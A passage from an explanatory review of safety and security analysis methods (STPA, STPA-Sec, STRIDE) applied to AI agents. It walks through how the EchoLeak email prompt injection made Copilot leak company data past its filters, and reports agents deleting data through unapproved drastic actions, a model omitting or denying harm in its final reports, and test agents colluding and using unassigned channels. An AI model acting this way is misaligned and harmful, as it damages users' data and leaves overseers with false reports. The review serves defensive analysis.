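Barrett and colleagues identified gradual decline without FRAM, using Leveson's observation that control systems often degrade as organizations become complacent. They recommend regular audits and a review of every significant change. FRAM adds an explanation of why several safeguards may weaken at the same time, which suggests auditing them together.

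The two studies differ more in coverage than in conclusions. Barrett and colleagues include models that behave well during testing and pursue other goals later, which the FRAM patterns leave out. Their study doesn't examine groups of agents or the layers of management and regulation above the people in charge, whereas most of the STECA findings concern management.

One of their imaginary cases has no close counterpart in the later paper. An intelligence agency uses an agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and staff tell it to flag every message that contains a certain term. The agent works out that this would produce more false alarms than the staff could handle, so it doesn't comply. The staff notice and force it to obey, which makes them more likely to miss a real threat. Here the staff give the unsafe command, and a safeguard that only made the agent more obedient would increase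 the danger.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence because they are not independent. Fillingham worked on both, both teams relied on Leveson and Thomas's handbook, and neither team had data from a company's running system.

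## STPA-Sec, which puts accidents and attacks in one analysis

William Young and Nancy Leveson designed STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA, so that safety and security engineers could share one analysis. The two professions mostly work apart and use different terms for similar things. Without a shared method, a company worried about both accidents and attacks could commission a separate analysis of its agent from each.

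### Why the attacker comes last

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, start from the goal that safety and security professionals share, which is to prevent losses. A nuclear power plant, for example, has to produce electricity without releasing radiation, and either a confused operator or a saboteur could prevent it from doing so.

Safety engineers usually handle accidents and security engineers handle attacks, but investigators may never learn whether the harm was intended. If an agent emails a confidential file to an outsider, the cause could be a planted instruction or the model's own mistake, and investigators may not be able to tell which from the logs.

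Young and Leveson also think that starting from threats relies too much on guesses about attackers. Defenders have to predict who will attack, with what skills and for what purpose, and the list of candidates is long and keeps changing. If they prepare for the wrong attacker, their barriers may not work. Preparing for the most sophisticated attacker doesn't solve this, because a simple error in the requirements may let in an amateur nobody considered. Vulnerabilities are probably far fewer than threats, and fixing one can stop several threats at once, including insider threats and threats nobody has thought of yet.

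They conclude that analysts should work down from losses, as in STPA, and consider attackers only near the end. By then the analysts know which functions an attacker would have to disrupt. They would keep ordinary security work, which they regard as sound tactics without a strategy.

Whether vulnerabilities are fewer depends on how broadly an analyst describes them. "The model can't reliably tell data from instructions" is a single vulnerability that countless emails could exploit. But that description is too broad for an engineer to fix, and the list of vulnerabilities grows as the analyst works out where in the design the problem matters. The analysis of the hiking-trail chatbot started from losses and still produced more than a thousand hazards. The argument is more convincing as advice about what to analyze first than as a promise that the analysis will take less work.

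### The same unsafe command from a mistake or a deception

A controller's process model can be wrong because of an accident or a deception. Suppose the crew of an air defense battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy one and fires. Whether the crew lost a signal by accident or someone faked one, the command and the loss are the same.

In a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, Leveson applies this to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. The hazard is that the centrifuges spin too fast, so the constraint is that they must never exceed a maximum speed. The unsafe control action was a command to speed up when they were already at the maximum. In one possible loss scenario, the controller treated them as turning more slowly than they were. A software error or an attacker could cause this mistake.

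STPA-Sec therefore has the same steps as STPA until the loss scenarios, although Young and Leveson often write "vulnerability" where a safety engineer would write "hazard". At that last step the analyst adds deliberate causes, as in the earlier example of the aircraft brakes, and considers whether an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or disclose each command and each piece of feedback.

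For the centrifuges, Leveson recommends a mechanical limiter or an analog speed gauge, and argues that the most effective controls are the same whether the cause is an accident or an attack. That seems right for the limiter, which works no matter what the software does, but it isn't true of every safeguard. A second digital sensor protects well against random sensor failures, but a worm that can falsify one reading may be able to falsify both. An analyst who lists both kinds of cause together still has to check each safeguard against each kind.

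### EchoLeak, an attack that began with one email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to extract company data by sending an employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began when the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, such as the rules on leave. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. Copilot found the email and followed the instructions in it, and the employee's software automatically sent data to the attacker when it displayed the answer. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the researchers' own summary, says that anything in the model's context could have leaked, including the chat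 history and any files Copilot had fetched.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats EchoLeak as a combination of capabilities. Copilot could receive text from outsiders, search company content, follow instructions in what it retrieved, and produce output that triggered a request to an outside server. Companies buy the product for the first two capabilities. Microsoft had installed filters against injected instructions and outgoing links, but the researchers got past them.

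Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, give the timeline:

- January 2025: the researchers report the flaw privately to Microsoft.
- April: Microsoft makes initial repairs.
- May: Microsoft completes the fix on its own servers, so customers don't have to do anything.
- June 11: Microsoft publishes its advisory, and the researchers publish their findings.

Nobody is known to have used the flaw against a customer. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), its entry in a public vulnerability database, lists its exploitation status as "none", and Aim Labs says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate only in that it worked on a real product.

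The database entry also contains a disagreement about severity. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both scores combine how easy the attack is with how much harm it does:

- Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3
- National Vulnerability Database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Both organizations score the ease of attack at 3.9. The factor of 1.08 applies only when a flaw in one component affects things outside that component's authority, and Microsoft judged that this flaw did. Microsoft also counted a small risk that an attacker could alter data. Much of the difference between the scores therefore comes from where each organization drew the boundary around Copilot.

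### The same design in STPA-Sec and in STRIDE

Nobody appears to have published an STPA-Sec analysis of EchoLeak. The entries below show what the method could produce from a general description of Copilot, although anyone writing them now already knows about the attack.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | Someone outside the company obtains confidential information |
| Hazard | Copilot's output can carry company data to an outside address without an employee's approval |
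| Unsafe control action | Copilot gives an answer that makes the employee's software contact an outside address and include confidential data in the request |
| Accidental loss scenario | A supplier's email contains a link to an order form. Copilot fills in the name of a secret project to be helpful, and the software opens the link to show a preview |
| Deliberate loss scenario | An outsider's email contains instructions to put company data in a link. Copilot treats them as part of the employee's request |

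An engineer could prevent both scenarios by stopping the software from contacting outside addresses when it displays an answer. The reader-list rule that would have protected the calendar agent could also work here, but only if the software treats that automatic request as a message to an outsider.

A STRIDE analysis of the same design might produce this list:

| Threat | Entry |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | An outsider's text passes for the employee's own request |
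| Tampering | An outsider's email changes the answer that the employee receives |
| Repudiation | No record connects the leaked data to the email that caused the leak |
| Information disclosure | Displaying an answer sends company data to an outside address |
| Denial of service | An outsider sends so many emails that they crowd useful documents out of Copilot's search results |
| Elevation of privilege | An outsider who can only send email gains the use of Copilot's access to company files |

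The disclosure and elevation entries describe EchoLeak well if the team has drawn a trust boundary around the model's context. *ASTRIDE* (2025) argues that traditional threat modeling doesn't capture prompt injection effectively and adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents. That category might remind a team to draw the boundary, but it wouldn't help them find the supplier's order form, because the supplier isn't an attacker.

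Microsoft had placed filters at several points along the attack's path, so its engineers had evidently expected attacks of this general kind. STPA-Sec might have helped them more by having them assume that safeguards fail than by listing threats. An analyst who assumes that the injection filter has missed an email has to find out what else would keep the data inside. If that is another filter, the analyst assumes that it fails too, and continues until they find a control that doesn't depend on recognizing suspicious text.

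Security engineers can reach the same conclusion without STPA-Sec. A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) explained that it tries to design systems so that a successful injection does customers no harm, rather than relying on blocking every injection. It distinguishes probabilistic defenses, such as a filter that catches most attacks, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but only the user can send it. Microsoft's guidance for developers also recommends assuming that injection is inevitable.

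But the constraint has to be broad enough to cover related attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes one called ShadowLeak, in which a planted email caused ChatGPT's research agent to send out data from a user's inbox. The request came from the service's own computers, so a company watching its employees' browsers might have seen nothing, and a rule about what an employee's software may contact would not have applied. A rule that no part of the system may send private data to an unapproved address would have covered both attacks. An analyst derives this sort of constraint by starting from the loss. In October 2025, GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) recorded another flaw through which an attacker could obtain information, in Copilot for Word.

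Strict constraints also make an agent less useful. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' view that an "underprivileged email" should "not be able to relate to privileged data". An STPA analyst could adopt this almost unchanged as a constraint, but Copilot could then not compare a customer's email with the company's contract, which an employee might reasonably ask it to do. Reddy and Gujral accept that separating outside mail from internal documents would make Copilot miss some relevant information. Blocking automatic outside requests would limit users much less.

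### Attackers look for the weakest point

One objection to a shared analysis is that accidents and attacks follow different patterns. In another chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book, Blokland and Reniers point out that accidents tend to repeat, so safety engineers can learn from statistics. Attackers keep inventing new tactics, which makes past figures a much poorer guide to what they will do. Blokland and Reniers recommend other tools for security, such as game theory.

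Some invented figures show how misleading an average can be. Suppose that dangerous text reaches an agent in ten different styles, all equally common. A filter misses 1% of the text in nine of the styles and 60% in the tenth. If the text arrives by accident, the filter misses:

(9 × 1% + 1 × 60%) / 10 = 6.9%

An attacker who tries every style and then uses only the tenth gets through 60% of the time. More generally, if style i makes up a share pᵢ of the text and the filter misses a share mᵢ of it, the miss rate for accidents is the average Σ pᵢmᵢ, while the miss rate for a well-informed attacker is the largest mᵢ. An engineer who measured only the average would underestimate that attacker's success rate by a factor of almost nine.

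Young and Leveson have a good reply to this objection. STPA-Sec, like STPA, assumes the worst case and doesn't use averages, so the objection counts more against a fault tree with a probability on every branch. But it also applies to STPA-Sec when a company has more scenarios than it can fix and ranks them by how often they have happened.

The worst case is also limited to what the analyst can imagine. An attacker may add new arrows to the control structure, as OpenAI's test agents did when they found a way to exchange messages. Microsoft used a public contest, LLMail-Inject, to look for attacks its own staff might not imagine. More than 800 people attacked defenses against prompt injection and produced over 370,000 prompts, far more than the number of loss scenarios an analyst would write. An STPA-Sec analysis could help the organizers of such a contest decide which functions people should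 attack.

### What the control diagram leaves out

Security engineers object more specifically that the control structure diagram shows commands and feedback, and a spy can read a company's files without changing either. If someone copies documents on their way from the company's storage to Copilot, Copilot still gives the right answer at the right time, so the analyst has no unsafe control action to record.

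Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, trace the problem to two omissions. The first is the channel that carries a command. In a cooling system, an analyst considers when "increase the water flow" would be dangerous, but not who could listen in on the line. The second is anything outside the control loops, such as stored data that no controller uses. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner made similar points in a 2016 critique, which Yu et al. cite, and added that the original method gives analysts little guidance on identifying deliberate causes.

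An analyst could see part of EchoLeak in a control structure, because the data left through Copilot's own output. But the attack also depended on implementation details, such as how the filters recognized a link, which a box labeled "filter" doesn't show.

Researchers have extended STPA-Sec to cover what it leaves out:

- STPA-SafeSec, proposed by Friedberg and colleagues in 2017, adds security constraints and links each box in the abstract diagram to the real components behind it. An analyst could then ask which program does the filtering and what it lets through.
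- STPA-DFSec, Yu's own version, replaces the control structure with a diagram of how data moves. The researchers tried it on a digital car key and concluded that it identified information problems more directly than STPA-Sec.
- STPA-Priv, proposed by Shapiro in 2016, brings privacy into the same steps.

Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, combined STPA-Sec with ordinary threat modeling to analyze a three-meter model of an autonomous cargo ship. They converted its control structure into a data flow diagram and found five threats that STPA-Sec alone had missed, mostly unencrypted links. Yu and colleagues object that a diagram converted this way omits whatever the control structure omitted. Torkildson's second attempt supports this objection, because when the team drew the data flows with security in mind from the start, it added elements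 such as a 4G connection that had no direct part in steering the ship.

Torkildson and colleagues therefore recommend a security analysis both before and after the safety analysis, which conflicts with Young and Leveson's advice to leave attackers until late. The evidence is weak, since the team had already analyzed the same ship in an earlier study and probably knew it better the second time. But the reasoning is sensible for an agent, because a connection that the designers think of as carrying only data can end up carrying instructions. A team could keep Young and Leveson's order and still draw both diagrams at the beginning.

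### Choosing a defense against a known attack

An analyst who starts from losses may end up with a good constraint but little idea how to enforce it. Torkildson and colleagues note that STPA-Sec, unlike other security methods, doesn't focus on countermeasures. For Copilot, an analyst could use the method to derive the constraint that outside text must not direct the agent, but not to find out which techniques make a model less likely to follow such text.

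Threat modelers have an advantage here because they can look up known attacks along with the usual defenses. Yu and colleagues, who favor starting from the system, agree that starting from threats is efficient when the threats are familiar. For example, in July Microsoft (2026) introduced a company email filter that detects prompt injections and quarantines those detected with the highest confidence. A company can turn on the filter without analyzing its losses, and the filter will probably stop many attacks copied from known ones.

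Defenders of STPA-Sec would answer that not all attacks are familiar. Yu and colleagues compare their approach to strengthening a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is, and say that threat-first methods may overlook new kinds of attack, especially on systems with little history. EchoLeak supports this view, because it got past a filter that Microsoft had built to detect injections. But once the analysis has established what the defense must protect, engineers still need to know which kinds of attack it must withstand, and catalogs of attacks are useful for that.

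### Combining STPA with STRIDE

*Extending STPA with STRIDE to identify cybersecurity loss scenarios* (De Souza, César and colleagues, 2020) joins the methods at that point. The paper observes that STPA has no threat model to help analysts find loss scenarios, and uses STRIDE for this purpose. For Copilot, an analyst could check the feedback that reaches the model against STRIDE's six types of threat. Under spoofing, the analyst might consider a fake email in a manager's name, and under tampering, an altered document in the company's own files. Both could lead to the unsafe answer in the table, but a rule that distrusts only outside email would not stop the altered document.

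*Workflow for Conflict and Reinforcement Identification Based on STPA and STRIDE* (Carniel, Bezerra and Hirata, 2025) proposes a procedure for finding where requirements from STPA and STRIDE conflict and where they reinforce each other. An agent could easily have both kinds of requirements. If every employee can stop the agent, someone will probably act quickly in an accident, but an attacker who takes over any employee's account can also shut it down. Two teams working separately might not notice this conflict until someone tried to build the stop button. Requiring a person's approval before the agent sends a file outside the company helps against both mistakes and theft.

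### STPA-Sec on language-model agents

Published uses of STPA-Sec on language-model agents are rare. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute recommended plain STPA for software built on language models in a 2024 talk, *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) also uses plain STPA, on a tool in which a language model helps engineers analyze hazards. One of the hazards is that a tampered description of the system steers the analysis, which an attacker could use to hide a danger from the engineers. The analysts therefore identified a deliberate cause without using the security extension.

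The clearest example of STPA-Sec itself comes from the same institute. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise about a swarm of drones that guards a military base. One person tells an agent what the swarm should do. The agent directs the drones through a tool server, and a vision model reports what their cameras detect.

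The defending team used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose protections. The attacking team used a modified version without knowing how the system was built. The attackers worked out what any such system must do, such as avoid obstacles and report intruders, and then looked for ways to make those functions go wrong. The defenders' design included every function they had inferred. This supports Young and Leveson's view that analysts can do much of their work without implementation details, though it also means that attackers can do the same.

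Both teams listed the same four losses but ranked them differently. The defenders put loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers put loss of information first. Defenders who spend money according to their own ranking could leave the attackers' top target least protected. The defenders also missed a hazard that the attackers listed, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

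Three attacks aimed to stop the system from raising an alarm about an intruder:

- The attackers disguise themselves as friendly troops. This failed because the defenders had planned identification tags for their own side.
- They wear patterns designed to confuse the vision model. The defenders had considered protections, but the researchers concluded that only a practical test could show whether these work.
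- They create ambiguous signs of activity elsewhere, and the drone leaves its route to investigate. The defenders had no protection, and the attack succeeded.

The defenders had failed to anticipate 11 of the 21 attacks, and 10 succeeded at least partly. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, which is generous given that these defenders anticipated only about half. No team used STRIDE or plain brainstorming for comparison, so the exercise can't show whether another method would have done better.

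It better supports another of their conclusions, that the method makes testers look at the whole system. Walsh and colleagues complain that people who test generative AI usually attack the model alone. The list here included prompt injection through the drones' physical surroundings, false alarms meant to corrupt the agent's memory, jammed radio links, drained batteries and an operator overwhelmed with alerts. Several of these could happen without an enemy. An attacker or a deer could draw away a drone that leaves its route to investigate anything ambiguous, and the engineer would have to change the same design rule in either case.

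## What incident records and trials of the methods show

The drone exercise measured how many attacks one group of defenders foresaw, but it did not measure which harms agents cause in practice. Two incident catalogs from autumn 2026 provide better evidence about those harms. Most trials of the methods are older, and none of those described below involved an AI agent.

### 199 incidents and their causes

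Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit deletion as part of a larger project, ROGUE-AI. Their software searched the web for agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and found 253. An event counted if an agent's action through a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. This included demonstrations on real products but not on research prototypes.

AI agents then compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's postmortem. They corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

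Of the 244 incidents that passed this check, the researchers kept the 199 that they could reproduce without training a model and in which the agent's own choice caused the harm. These criteria ruled out failures of a supplier's infrastructure and cases where an agent did what a malicious owner wanted.

| Source of the incident | Incidents | Attacker involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in real use | 72 | 62 had no attacker; 2 were prompt injections |
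| Attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product | 89 | 88 had an attacker; 76 were prompt injections |
| Developers' own evaluations | 28 | Nearly all had no attacker, judging by the totals |
| Attack campaigns described in threat reports | 10 | All had an attacker |

Researchers have therefore mostly demonstrated a kind of attack that accounts for very little of the known harm. In the 72 cases of real harm, the most common result was lost data (32 cases). The most common causes were the agent acting on the wrong target (23) and taking a drastic step that nobody had to approve (21). In one case, a user had told an assistant built on OpenClaw only to suggest which emails to delete. The assistant condensed its context to save space, lost that instruction, and deleted more than 200 emails.

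Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, or from about 1 a month to nearly 8. Incidents with an attacker rose much less, from 50 to 59. Some of the difference may be because developers published more about their own tests, since those tests account for almost a third of the incidents without an attacker.

Language models assigned the labels, so some are probably wrong. Another model relabeled the 72 cases of real harm, and its labels for whether there was an attacker matched the originals in 66 of them. Even if the original labels missed an attacker in all six other cases, 56 of the 72 would still have no attacker.

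### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

A news report may blame the wrong thing. To check, Wang and colleagues built two offline copies of an incident that differ only in the hazard the report blames. In the Replit case, the tests in one copy use the live database, while those in the other use a temporary one. The same model then works in both copies, and the effect of the hazard on that model is:

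effect = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

Ordinary code decides whether harm occurred by inspecting the files, database rows and sent mail at the end. It ignores the agent's own account.

Researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents, each with one version that included the hazard blamed for the incident and one that didn't, and ran five models three times in each version. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. This is strong evidence that these hazards can cause the reported harms, although it can't prove that they did so in the original incidents.

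In the main runs, at least one of the five current models did harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. The paper's headline figure, that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of replications, also counts those in which only an older or weaker model did harm, and some that the researchers first had to adjust. Results also vary between models and products. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the Replit records in 60 additional runs, and two other models asked for permission when they ran inside commercial coding tools.

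Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. This supports Bellay and colleagues' complaint that researchers concentrate too much on the model. Better models still help. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the team tested later on 63 of the replications, caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

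The agents rarely seemed to recognize the danger. In 64 of 164 harmful runs by two of the models, a tool's output had already shown the hazard before the agent acted. In none of the 164 did the agent mention it. The researchers therefore tried adding a note after every tool output, using the replications in which each model had most often done harm:

- A note that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests delete the live database, reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful runs to 1 in 40. The other models still did harm in up to 62% of runs.
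- A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%.

Repeating the rule in the user's message also did little, leaving harm at 67% to 80%. These results give a practical reason to look for specific hazards in advance, because an engineer has to know what the danger is to write the useful kind of note.

The team also recreated the start of the Hugging Face incident, when agents first used a message board that nobody had assigned to them. The team ran 70 agents in separate containers and made the task impossible for half of them by giving their decryption keys to other agents. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents asked for their keys there. When the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, no agent posted. An analyst who read the configuration file while drawing the control structure could have added the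 missing arrow between the agents.

### A second catalog with a larger share of attacks

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. One person assigned or settled the labels, and another reviewed every record. In 92 events, no adversary supplied the trigger, and 87 of those did real harm.

The researchers compared their catalog with InjecAgent, a widely used test of prompt injection. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 tools that a user might call with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 basic cases. In every case, the attacker's instruction appears in a tool's output. An agent could pass them all and still delete the wrong database, because no case tests what the agent does when there is no attacker. To test that, an evaluator would have to vary conditions such as the workload, the agent's permissions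 and how it recovers from errors.

The criticism is fair, but the figure of 92 overstates how many failures without an adversary involve the kind of agent InjecAgent tests. It includes robots and other machines that don't use generative AI, as well as cases where a person acted on an AI system's output. For generative systems that acted themselves, the catalog has 38 failures without an adversary, 34 of them harmful, and 44 harmful attacks. The two catalogs therefore differ on whether attacks or failures without an adversary are more common.

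| Catalog | Harmful, with an attacker | Harmful, no attacker | Share with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | 62 | 86% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 44 | 34 | 44% |

The rows exclude harm that researchers caused while demonstrating a flaw. They also exclude the ten attack campaigns that Wang and colleagues drew from threat reports. Adding those campaigns would lower the first percentage only to 76%.

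Different rules about which incidents to count probably explain much of the remaining gap. Wang and colleagues leave out agents that obeyed a malicious owner, while Kumar and colleagues have a category for misuse. Kumar and colleagues also start three years earlier, which gives less weight to the recent rise in accidents. They work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose. The finding that most harm has no attacker comes from one catalog and shouldn't be treated as an established fact about agents.

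### What Google DeepMind's monitoring adds

Both catalogs depend on somebody making an incident public. Google DeepMind's review of a million coding tasks doesn't, so it could in principle show how often agents go wrong. Shah and Flynn report that most of the flagged events were not adversarial, but they don't publish the number of events or the exact percentage.

That finding is mainly about whether agents were working against the company, because DeepMind's list of threats treats the agent itself as the possible insider. It provides little evidence of how often outsiders tried to manipulate the agents. Agents doing a company's internal coding probably also see less hostile text than an agent that reads mail from strangers. DeepMind has still used the review in building a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The monitor can respond to problems such as unintentional data deletion.

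### Whether accidents matter more than attacks

Even if Wang and colleagues' counts are right, accidents may not be the greater danger. A user notices quickly when a database disappears, but a thief can copy the data and leave the original in place. Suppose an accident is r times as likely as an attack to become public. The true ratio of accidents to attacks is then:

62 / (10 × r)

Accidents and attacks would be equally common if r were 6.2, but nobody has measured r. Evidence of an attack can also disappear before anyone looks for it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that EU rules require companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, and that six months may be too short to recognize a compromise that an attacker introduced gradually.

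Accidents can also stay hidden. In Wang and colleagues' replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs. A user who relied on that message might never report the accident.

Frequency also says nothing about severity. Kumar and colleagues count a malware campaign as one record however many victims it has. If an average attack does s times as much damage as an average accident, the ratio of total damage is:

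62 / (10 × r × s)

With r and s both at 2.5, the two totals are almost equal. These values are invented, but they show that fairly modest differences in reporting and severity would be enough to cancel the apparent lead of accidents. Some harms are also harder to reverse than others. PocketOS recovered its database, but a company can't make a leaked file secret again.

Attacks may also be rare because defenses work. Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve injection exploits against real products, including EchoLeak, and the five current models they tested caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs. The planted text reached the model in 108 of the 166 runs with logs, so in most cases the model received the instructions but didn't follow them. After the researchers adjusted eight of the exploits, five still worked against GPT-4.1-mini, an older model. If developers stopped training models to resist injections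 because so few cause harm, more would probably succeed.

Other kinds of attack work much better on current models. The table gives the share of runs that ended in harm when the hazard was present.

| Model | No attacker | All attacks | Prompt injection and similar | Malicious tool or plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% |
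| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% |

All five models did more harm in replications without an attacker than under prompt injection, as Wang and colleagues emphasize, but for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the difference is a single percentage point. When all attacks are included, three of the five models did more harm with an attacker than without one. The rates also depend on which incidents the researchers rebuilt, so they don't predict how often an agent will do harm in a company.

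An attacker can also change tactics when a defense works. With checks such as allowlists and spending limits in place, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm in 5 of 144 runs. When the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to get around the checks, the model did harm in 30 of 69 runs.

Pustozerova and colleagues offer another explanation for the small number of known attacks: criminals overwhelmingly prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. The studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were common in companies. That preference could change quickly if agents become an easier way to break in. The incident figures are a good reason for a team to start testing for accidents, but they don't justify testing less for attacks.

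### How many threats STRIDE finds

The best measurements of STRIDE come from a study of ordinary software, published in 2015, long before the current AI agents. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, observed 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analyzed a system for publishing digital newspapers. Two security experts checked the results and calculated two scores for each team:

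- precision = correct threats reported / all threats reported
- recall = correct threats reported / all threats the team should have reported

The teams' average precision was 0.81 and their average recall was 0.36, so most of the threats they reported were correct, but they missed almost two thirds of the threats. They found about 1.8 correct threats an hour, excluding documentation time. In the third year, four more teams analyzed a version with login and access controls, and their precision and recall were slightly lower.

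Teams varied widely around these averages. One found 53 of 55 threats, while another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more hours didn't find more threats. A manager who knows only that a team used STRIDE therefore knows little about how complete its list of threats is. Professionals might do better than students, though these students had more training in the method than Microsoft's engineers typically received.

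The experts counted a threat as overlooked only if it appeared in STRIDE's own catalog. If the teams had analyzed the calendar agent and missed the notification that never reached Bob, the experts would not have counted it. The recall of 0.36 therefore measures how well people apply the checklist, and the share of all possible harms they find would be lower.

Using the method improved the students' designs. Before the analysis, the third-year teams assumed that users would log in, without specifying how. Afterward, they specified hard-to-guess passwords, secure connections for sending them, and sessions that expire.

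### Finding the threats that matter most

A long list of threats is less useful if it leaves out the serious ones. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts decide which assets are most important before looking for threats. Two small teams of automotive experts, one using each method, analyzed a phone app that updates a vehicle's software.

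| Result | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 |
| High-priority threats among them | 4 | 8 |
| Entries too vague to assess | 15 | 0 |

The eSTRIDE team found all four high-priority threats on the STRIDE team's list, plus four more. One of the STRIDE team's vague entries read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." An engineer would not know from this what to change. For the same danger, the eSTRIDE team explained what data an attacker could collect and how they could use it.

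This supports Young and Leveson's advice to begin with the losses people most need to prevent, even though eSTRIDE looks only for attacks. Only one team used each method, so the difference could come from the people involved. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) added a second industrial case and again found that the methods produced the same number of threats, with twice as many high-priority ones from eSTRIDE.

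### Google's use of STPA on its own services

Google has used STPA to look for failures in the software that runs its services. In a 2021 pilot by Falzone and Thomas, two engineers worked part-time for five months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the defects they found, if known earlier, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is impressive for so little work, but it is a judgment made in hindsight and doesn't show whether the engineers would have recognized the defects as important before the incidents.

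An article by Google's engineers for the computing association USENIX describes a program called the rightsizer, which saves computing resources by lowering the quota of any service that regularly uses less than its share. The obvious unsafe control action is to lower a quota below what the service needs. Engineers had paid close attention to the rightsizer's calculation, but less to the usage figures it received for each service.

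In 2021, the rightsizer received a figure that was too low for a critical service and calculated a much smaller quota. The system waited several weeks before applying the change so that somebody could object, but it sent no notice that a change was pending. Nobody objected, and the change caused a major outage. The rightsizer had processed the figure as its designers intended. An analyst who traced the feedback as well as the commands could have found both the unreliable figure and the missing notice.

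Google's engineers chose STPA partly because they found the data flow diagrams used with STRIDE overwhelming beyond 100 elements. They report that analyses taking only weeks of an engineer's time have found hundreds of scenarios that could cause an outage before any of them did. Google has continued to invest in STPA since it began training with a class of 40 in 2021, and Klein, Barroso and Holtaus were still teaching it to outside engineers in March 2026 (*STPA for Software Workshop*, 2026).

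These accounts show that STPA finds real problems in complex software, but they can't be compared with the STRIDE studies. Google reports what its analysts found but not what they missed, so there is no figure for recall. It would help to know how many outages occurred in systems after engineers had analyzed them, and how many of the hundreds of scenarios turned out not to matter.

### STPA on AI systems that aren't agents

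*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin dosing system, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. None is a language-model agent, though the insulin system, like an agent, acts without waiting for a person's approval.

They found that the four steps still worked, but that analysts had to think differently about some of them. People agree that a plane crash is a loss, but the losses listed for the image generators included loss of creativity and diversity, which are harder to define and which people may disagree about. The researchers therefore recommend consulting a wide range of stakeholders before starting.

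They also found that an AI system's place in the control structure can change. The sepsis system is meant to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow its warnings, the system effectively directs their work. An AI agent's role could change in the same way if managers told employees to accept its decisions, and the old diagram would then be wrong even though the software had not changed.

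An analyst who tested only the sepsis model could find its accuracy acceptable and miss that a doctor might misunderstand a warning and make the wrong diagnosis. Rismani and colleagues found this kind of hazard by including the doctor in the diagram. They also found that feedback was missing between the people who collect data and those who train models on it.

STPA describes relationships as commands and feedback, which doesn't capture shared decisions or social influence well. This limitation is especially relevant to groups of agents. OpenAI's test agents persuaded each other to join an attack without any of them being formally in charge, so an analyst using only commands and feedback could have trouble describing what happened.

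The study is better evidence that analysts can use STPA on AI systems than that STPA finds most of those systems' hazards. Its lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against earlier research and with experts. No other group analyzed the same systems with a different method.

### What a fair comparison would need

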